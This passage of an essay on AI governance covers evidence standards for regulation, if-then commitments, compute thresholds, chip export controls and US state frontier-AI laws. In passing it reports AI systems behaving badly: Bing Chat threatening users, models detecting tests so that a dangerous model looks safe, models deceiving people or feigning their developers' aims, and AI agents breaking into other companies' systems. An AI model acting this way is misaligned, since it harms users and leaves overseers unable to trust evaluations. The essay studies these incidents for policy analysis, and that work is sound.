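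Five of the seventeen, including Bommasani, also worked on the California report, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto. Medicine can often rely on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too young for that, so the report accepts a broad range of evidence, including simulations, comparisons with past technologies, and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Such evidence can help predict harm before it occurs, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

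Climate change is the report's best example of a prediction that should have counted as evidence. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. A government that insisted on observed damage would have ignored good evidence. It also would not have found that evidence by trusting the company's public statements.

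The California report also asks policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what older technologies already allow. If a chatbot only tells a would-be attacker what a search engine would, its marginal risk is close to zero. Based on the evidence available in early 2025, the report treats harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations as established. It describes the evidence for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing.

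Casper and colleagues don't reject any of these kinds of evidence, but they object that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will systematically neglect some problems. Companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but it may still describe that group in subtly worse terms.

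A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before the one that killed its crew, and those successes helped engineers discount warnings. The people who gather evidence about AI are also not all neutral, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

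Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". An industry can abuse such calls, but the comparison doesn't show that the researchers who make them about AI are doing so. Tobacco companies were also denying a harm that doctors had already measured, whereas nobody has measured the chance that people will lose control of AI. And the biases that Casper and colleagues list all lead people to underestimate harm, but the episode with AI and pathogens shows that advocates can overstate it.

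Casper and colleagues' complaint about vagueness is stronger. The 2024 article set four milestones, beginning with a classification of risks and research on the marginal risk of each. They point out that a detailed classification already existed when the article appeared. A legislator can't use a milestone to decide when to act if she can't tell whether researchers have reached it. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the article's seventeen authors had ties to technology companies that it didn't list. Several have since disclosed such ties in print. The ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

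### Rules that produce evidence

The two sides disagree less about specific measures than this argument suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, though not always a sufficient one, but it is a reason to adopt the label sooner because the label provides some of the missing information.

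Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for governments, nearly all about institutions, documents and scrutiny. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these goals and the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute. The California report recommends many of the same things, including disclosure of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, and reporting of harm after release.

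Compulsory disclosure matters partly because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can help the other side in court. A voluntary system may therefore reward the company that investigates least. Casper and colleagues want developers to have to document their risk assessments, and courts to be able to compare developers' documents. This could still produce bland documents written by lawyers, so outsiders also need to test the models. Many companies threaten in their terms of service to ban researchers who do that. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such testing.

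Incident reporting rules must specify which events count, what reports must contain, who files them and who receives them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines, and that someone has to read the reports. The US cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting system may cost billions of dollars over ten years. Incident reports are also least useful for the largest risks, because a catastrophe is reported only after it has happened.

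Whistleblowers can warn people earlier, but existing laws mostly protect employees who report lawbreaking. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. The California report therefore suggests that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk more broadly. They would also have to decide whether to cover contractors. Doing so would expose more problems but cost companies more.

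The disagreement over compute thresholds is also mostly about what a rule does to the companies it covers. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies to a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order used 10²⁶. The California report calls thresholds imperfect proxies, since danger doesn't suddenly increase at a round number, and advises governments to match each threshold to the purpose of the rule. Computation is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while test results come later and the number of users later still. Casper and colleagues accept that it is crude, but they think it is good enough for a registration rule. At worst, a company fills in a form unnecessarily, whereas the same error in a rule that forbids release could keep a useful and harmless product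 off the market.

Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* applies the same approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It recommends that governments gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules, partly through *sandboxes*, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Its research agenda has 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones, on how agents work, what effects they have, and which interventions succeed.

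A sandbox lets officials learn before the public bears the risk, so it would help the regulators in Callander's race. But careful companies may be the most willing to enter one, which would make the technology look safer than it is. The agenda also describes reliability and security problems that were slowing the adoption of agents, which left policymakers time to prepare. Agents have improved a lot since then, so much of that time is gone. The forty-five questions are a good guide for researchers, but a government needs to know which answers would lead it to act.

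### How an if-then commitment works

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated AI capability appears. It lets people make a proposal before they agree on the size of the risk. In 2016, Karnofsky thought regulation was premature. He helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

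His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model can do this, its developer has to meet two conditions:

- It may offer the model only in ways that make even a determined user reliably fail to get the advice.
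- It may store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A developer that can't meet both conditions may not release or even keep the model. The second condition is necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

In principle, researchers could test for the trigger by giving novices the model, money and basic equipment, asking them to build the weapon, and comparing them with a group that had no AI. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers have to approximate it. They can set a laboratory task that is about as hard but uses a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the AI in a chat, to find out which steps novices need most help with. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about biology. If it does badly, it is probably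 far from the trigger, but if it does well, researchers have learned little and need a harder test.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the term "limit evals" for the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. A model that passes one might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could then show this. Karnofsky therefore thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

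The developer also has to start work before a model reaches the trigger. Suppose better security takes 12 months to build, and models usually reach the trigger 18 months after passing an early warning test. A developer that starts at the warning finishes six months early. If progress doubles in speed, the 18 months become nine and the developer finishes three months late. The safety margin therefore has to grow when AI development accelerates.

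Sceptics and worried people can both accept such a promise because they expect it to cost different amounts. If testing costs 1 unit and the precautions cost 50, someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of reaching the trigger expects to pay 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to pay 41, but also expects the precautions to prevent a disaster. They still have to agree that the capability would be dangerous if it appeared, and the sceptic has to trust that the test won't raise false alarms.

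Karnofsky thinks only some risks suit this approach. If a precaution is easy, companies should just take it. He looks for capabilities that might appear fairly soon and could plausibly cause more than $100 billion of damage, or would be quite likely to cause more than $10 billion. The precautions must also be difficult enough to need preparation. His six candidates include AI that automates or dramatically accelerates AI research.

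### Vague triggers and revocable promises

"Dramatically accelerates" is still too vague for an evaluator to test. Karnofsky finds a similar problem in early company policies, which referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" or "significantly enabling" an amateur. A model that does badly on easy tests counts as safe under almost any interpretation of these phrases. As models improve, the interpretation starts to matter, and the company that wants to release the model usually chooses which one to use.

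A numerical threshold doesn't solve the problem if nobody can measure precisely enough whether it has been crossed. Suppose Anthropic had promised to take some precaution once its progress doubled in speed. METR's central estimate was a doubling, but the range around that estimate was so wide that the company and its critics could have argued indefinitely about whether the promise applied. Evaluators testing a model's abilities may also miss an ability because they didn't prompt the model well, or see one that isn't there because the model has memorised similar tasks. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect that they are being tested, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

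The developer's promise therefore has to include the burden of proof. Under one version, the developer acts when evaluators show that a model has the ability. Under a stricter one, it acts when they can no longer rule this out, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The stricter version will cause more false alarms, but the developer won't be able to use poor tests as an excuse to do nothing.

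The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what triggers people would have written in 2020, such as an AI that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now done this or come close, and that companies should pause development as they would have promised to. Triggers are easy to choose in hindsight, and people in 2020 might have written narrower ones. But the essay does identify a real danger that people get used to each new ability and raise the threshold. Writing the trigger down in advance makes this harder to do unnoticed.

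A company can still withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with part of its policy in February 2026. Such a promise is weakest when it should take effect, because the model has just become more valuable, the precautions will soon be expensive, and competitors may have promised nothing. Sceptics who signed because they expected the trigger never to matter also have the most reason to reconsider.

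A law could hold companies to their promises, but it would be harder to correct. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, favours releasing risk policies early and improving them through use, as companies do with their products. This is reasonable, because thorough research on every trigger could take years, while companies continued to build more capable models. But a company that is free to improve its policy can also weaken it. A legislature could guard against this and still allow improvements by fixing the precaution in law and letting an agency update the tests. Under a voluntary policy, a company could agree not to loosen a precaution after a model has passed the early warning test.

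For AI that speeds up AI research, the right response is as unsettled as the trigger for it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* acknowledges that nobody knows which precautions would be appropriate, and falls back on a pause. A legislator who thinks the evidence is too thin to justify a pause could attach a smaller response to the same trigger. If outside evaluators can't rule out that a developer's progress has doubled in speed, the developer would have to give a government agency the underlying figures within a month. If the alarm turned out to be false, the company would only have done some paperwork. Otherwise, officials would have much of the evidence they need to decide whether to ask for more.

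## What the research has and has not produced

Since 2022, governments and companies have adopted several measures that researchers on advanced AI had proposed, including limits on chip exports and laws that make developers publish safety plans. But many people can have the same idea, so a law that resembles an earlier proposal may not have been influenced by it.

### How to show influence

Dates are the easiest thing to check. Wallsten cites a paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposing that cloud computing companies check their customers' identities. They posted it on 20 October 2023, ten days before President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. The paper itself can hardly have shaped the order, although Egan and Heim may have spoken to officials before they published it.

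When a law resembles a paper, a shared unusual detail is stronger evidence of influence than a shared general idea. Suppose officials who have read a paper have a 90% chance of putting incident reporting in their law, and officials who haven't read it have a 60% chance, because the idea is fairly obvious. If the law includes incident reporting, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the officials had read the paper should raise that estimate only to 60%. Now suppose the law contains an unusual number from the paper, which officials would have a 50% chance of using if they had read it and a 5% chance if they hadn't. That match alone would raise the estimate from 50% to 91%.

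If a paper's author joins the government and helps write the rule, officials clearly knew about the research. It is harder to tell what the government would have done without that person. It might have adopted the same rule two years later, or a cruder one at the same time.

Most people who describe this influence have a reason to exaggerate it. Researchers and funders want credit, while opponents of the rules want to show that a small group captured the government.

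### Chip studies and US export controls

In 2017, Carrick Flynn could recommend very little to governments. By April 2020, he worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and that month he and Saif Khan published a study, cited in CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. They recommended that the United States restrict exports of the machines that make these chips, as Export Compliance Daily reported that July in *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020). They warned that this depended on allies doing the same.

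In 2020, Muehlhauser listed Khan's work among research that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, though probably only by a very small amount. The controls didn't exist yet, so he wasn't judging the work in hindsight.

Several CSET researchers then joined the Biden administration. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He brought in Ben Buchanan, another senior CSET researcher, and Khan went to the National Security Council. Wired's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a breakfast at which Matheny and his colleague Tarun Chhabra told Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, that they were planning something big. About six months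 later, on 7 October 2022, the administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

The government was already moving in this direction. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies April 2018 as the decisive moment for China's leaders, because the United States then imposed extremely strict controls on the telecommunications company ZTE. CSIS recounts elsewhere that the first Trump administration also tried to stop Huawei and its chip manufacturer, SMIC, from making chips beyond a certain level. Estevez told Wired that he and Chhabra argued all the time, but not about the direction.

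Some tightening was therefore likely anyway, but the researchers probably made it happen sooner and shifted its target from particular Chinese companies to the computing power China could use for AI. This is strong evidence of influence, though the influence came more from the people than from their papers, which fits Dafoe's guess about where the value of research lies. The administration also didn't wait for the allied cooperation that Khan and Flynn had considered essential.

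Critics object that CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, and that its billionaire backer, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, which later supported the controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. They disagree about whether the influence was proper, but neither position makes it less likely that the influence existed.

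The ban on selling China the most advanced chips still stands, but the government has loosened and tightened the wider policy. In August 2025 President Trump said Nvidia and AMD would hand over 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in return for export approvals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) described many specialists leaving the Commerce Department and deep cuts at the National Security Council, so the government had lost much of the expertise behind the 2022 controls.

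On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give such companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. The new rule also formally rescinded a broader Biden rule from January 2025, which the government had never enforced.

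### Compute thresholds

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Matheny was running RAND by then, and one of the fullest accounts of RAND's part in the order comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz. In a 2024 letter for the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had given Congress on 19 September 2023. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting rule. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had only made initial recommendations for some provisions.

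Even the smaller role counts as influence, but the match with the testimony is weaker evidence than Cruz suggests, because the official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If his colleagues were already helping the White House, he may have been telling Congress what they were proposing. The match doesn't show that any study persuaded anyone, or why the threshold was 10²⁶.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower than the American one, which makes it harder to show that the two governments took the idea from the same source. Regulators could also have thought of it themselves, since American export controls already relied on computing speed in the 1990s.

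The number is easier to trace inside the United States. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ as a threshold in their laws on the most capable models. The three legislatures are unlikely to have picked this figure independently. Biden's executive order used the same threshold, and the states adopted it even though Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, before any of the three laws passed.

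A more recent Trump order on frontier models sets up a voluntary system and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. The EU's threshold is still law. The American states' threshold may soon need revision. Only a handful of models exceeded it in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule written for a few exceptional models would cover a large part of the industry.

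### Capability tests and company safety frameworks

Researchers influenced companies more directly than they influenced legislatures, because they helped write the companies' safety policies. Berger and Oehlsen name METR, the Carnegie Endowment, a British government department and three AI companies among the developers of if-then safety policies, and say their organisation funded some of this work.

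Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic hoped competitors would adopt similar policies, and that these policies would become industry standards or inform laws.

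Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with strengthening its own safeguards and leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the company's review in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (published as thezvi). California and New York then made such frameworks compulsory. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit for its competitors' policies, and those companies might have written something similar under public pressure. But they are much less likely to have each chosen independently to tie specific precautions to specific capabilities.

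Anthropic's promise to pause was potentially its most burdensome. In February 2026 the company dropped it for cases where a competitor has already released a comparable or better model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and has agreed to let outsiders review its risk reports.

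Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, and it means the old promise had an uncertain sign, in Muehlhauser's sense. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so researchers could have examined this objection before the company made the promise. Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, supported the revision. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

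The new goals are substantive. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The goal was for the system to match everything that the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme had found, and Anthropic says it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This work is useful, but a promise to build something is easier to keep than a promise to stop, and the company judged its own success.

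Six companies made broader promises on 29 September 2026, when executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. The accord establishes no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It is also not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and several companies whose leaders attended the meeting, including Microsoft, did not sign.

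Experts recommended outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities in 2023, but many other people did too, so the accord's similarity to the experts' recommendations is weak evidence of their influence. The accord also followed reports that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and those incidents probably explain its timing better than any paper does.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

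In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Wallsten calls a leading synthesis of proposals for evaluations, incident reporting and risk management at companies that train the most capable models. In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which overlapped with these proposals but went further. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly and would have exposed them to liability. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill after the technology industry objected.

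The California report's influence on legislation is unusually easy to trace. Bommasani and colleagues published the final version on 17 June 2025, after Anderljung and others had reviewed the draft. The next month, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Wiener amended another bill, SB 53, to add transparency rules and stronger protection for whistleblowers, both of which the report had recommended. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

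*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and colleagues, traces the law's approach back to the California report. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what they say. Some of the paper's writers had also worked on the report, so they aren't neutral about its importance, but the dates and content support their account. This is the clearest case of a report shaping a law.

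The report had less effect on how strict the law was. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes how legislators dropped safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied them. New York's RAISE Act seems to have changed similarly. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but Mondaq's list of duties under the enacted law includes no such ban.

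California removed outside audits from its law, but Illinois then became the first state to require them, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. A federal draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) would also require outside audits, but would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI.

| Measure | Standing in early December 2026 | Main duties on developers | Outside audits |
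|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Follow safety protocols, keep the ability to shut models down, face liability | Every year |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Became law in December 2025 | Similar to SB 53 | Not required |
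| SB 315 (Illinois) | Became law in July 2026 | Similar to SB 53 | Every year |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Publish a safety framework, disclose risk assessments before release | Every six months |

California law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, but the state may soon go further. On 18 November it published recommendations for new legislation that include safety and security standards and emergency measures, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Meanwhile, a task force in the US Department of Justice is targeting the state's existing laws.

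Researchers in this area move to AI companies and funders as well as to government. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at California's emergency services office, and two others have gone to Coefficient Giving. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write the California report, has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. They take their knowledge with them, but it becomes harder to tell whether their proposals reflect their research or their employer's interests.

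### What is still missing

Ten years of work have not produced an agreed estimate of the risks. Company testing was supposed to help, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's review of its policy found no consensus on how much risk particular models pose, especially in biology.

Nobody has shown that inspectors could verify an international agreement to limit AI. Researchers have worked out on paper how often inspectors would need to examine chips, and have proposed hardware that reports its location or what it has been used for. They have few firm figures for how much this hardware would cost or how long it would take to build. Wallsten finds that recent attempts to govern AI have generally not produced verifiable commitments between countries. The Council of Europe opened the first legally binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but as of March 2026 it was not yet in force and its enforcement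 mechanisms were untested.

There is also very little evidence that the adopted rules reduce risk. In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too early to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). More time will only partly help, because the law applies to any large developer whose models Californians can use, which leaves almost no comparable companies outside it. Catastrophes are also too rare for their frequency to show whether a law works. If a law halved the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would rise only from 99% to 99.5%, so several years without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the law worked.

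Researchers can more easily study whether companies change their behaviour. Early work on the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 found that compliance varied by when a company signed. None of the seven leading companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index scored above C+ overall. Grades like these show which companies follow the graders' recommendations, but not whether the recommendations make anyone safer.

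After four years of export controls, analysts still disagree about their results. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that limits on chipmaking equipment have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls have accelerated China's efforts to replace American equipment. Both could be right if the controls slow China at first but later leave it less dependent on American equipment. Neither finding would settle whether slowing China makes a catastrophe less likely, because that depends on what American developers do with their lead.

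### The orphaned policies

In 2025 Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies, good ideas that he thought nobody had properly drafted or promoted. His list is a useful test because he noted what each one lacked.

| Idea | What Green-Lowe found missing | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause committing firms to share windfall profits | Text for a company charter | No clear progress |
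| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | A letter for officials to sign | Companies agreed to meet on standards, apparently without a waiver |
| Strict liability for AI harms | Bills for each state | Little; California only lets courts consider voluntary audits |
| Visas for AI researchers | A bill or regulation | No clear progress |
| Compulsory insurance | Amount of cover and exclusions | No clear progress |
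| Public grants for safety research | A costed proposal | A federal draft offers $300 million, but to a testing office |
| International crisis hotline | Staff, powers and procedures | The United States and China agreed to create one |
| Monitoring of computing power | Inspectors, penalties and hardware costs | New rules on who uses chips abroad; senators are considering chip tracking |
| Ban or boycott of autonomous weapons | Treaty text or a US rule | No clear progress |
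| Company adherence to industry standards | Promises and scorecards | State laws require published frameworks, which companies write themselves |
| Researchers' access to models | Minimum terms of access | Some companies admit outside evaluators voluntarily |

The hotline has advanced furthest. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, both governments announced a communication channel for what Beijing calls AI incidents and Washington calls SI incidents, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. But according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither had explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. Green-Lowe had asked nearly the same questions a year earlier, and officials will need answers to operate the channel.

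Progress on monitoring has come mainly from US competition with China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in certain countries must now identify their end users, and that the House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. These measures could help a government find out who is training large models, but they weren't designed to reveal a dangerous training run at an American company.

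Outside access to models has also grown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get access similar to an employee's, and proposes requiring this by law. Green-Lowe had warned that restrictions on what researchers may say could defeat the purpose of access. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that such restrictions are a practical problem.

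Governments and companies have taken up several of the ideas at least in part, though none exactly as Green-Lowe wanted, and there is no sign that his list prompted this. The ideas that progressed fastest suited a summit or a trade dispute, while no similar event suited the windfall clause or compulsory insurance.

### Two readings of the record

On a favourable reading, a very small field shaped the first rules on frontier AI. People from one university centre helped design the chip controls, and RAND staff helped write Biden's executive order on AI. Safety frameworks began as an idea among researchers, then became company policy, and later law in three states. Moses cites an estimate that only about fifteen people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California, whose law other states have copied. If that is even roughly right, each of them has had far more influence than a typical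 policy researcher.

On the unfavourable reading, the field has achieved little. Wallsten lists SB 1047, Biden's order and the international AI summits as attempts that governments vetoed, revoked or significantly weakened, although he credits the wider process with some lasting results. The frameworks leave companies to write most of their own rules, and the one with the clearest promise to pause no longer contains it. Washington was already restricting Chinese access to chips, and any government alarmed by AI would eventually have asked for tests and incident reports even without this research. According to Encode, an advocacy group, the White House considered compulsory pre-release testing in 2026 as it met companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model with far greater hacking ability than earlier models. The new model had prompted that discussion, and the government later settled for a voluntary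 system.

The second reading is partly out of date, because Wallsten wrote in March 2026, before Illinois required audits and before European authorities could enforce their rules on general-purpose models. Its two main complaints, that governments would have adopted the same rules without the research and that those rules are weak, also don't fit together well. The weakness of the rules counts little against the research unless better research could have strengthened them, and in that case research matters more than the sceptics allow.

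The evidence best supports a view between these two. Researchers had more effect on the form of the rules than on whether there would be any, and politicians kept the parts that cost companies least. Export controls are the main exception, because they are compulsory and have cost American companies a great deal of business. They have survived largely because many politicians, including some with no interest in slowing AI at home, want to stay ahead of China.
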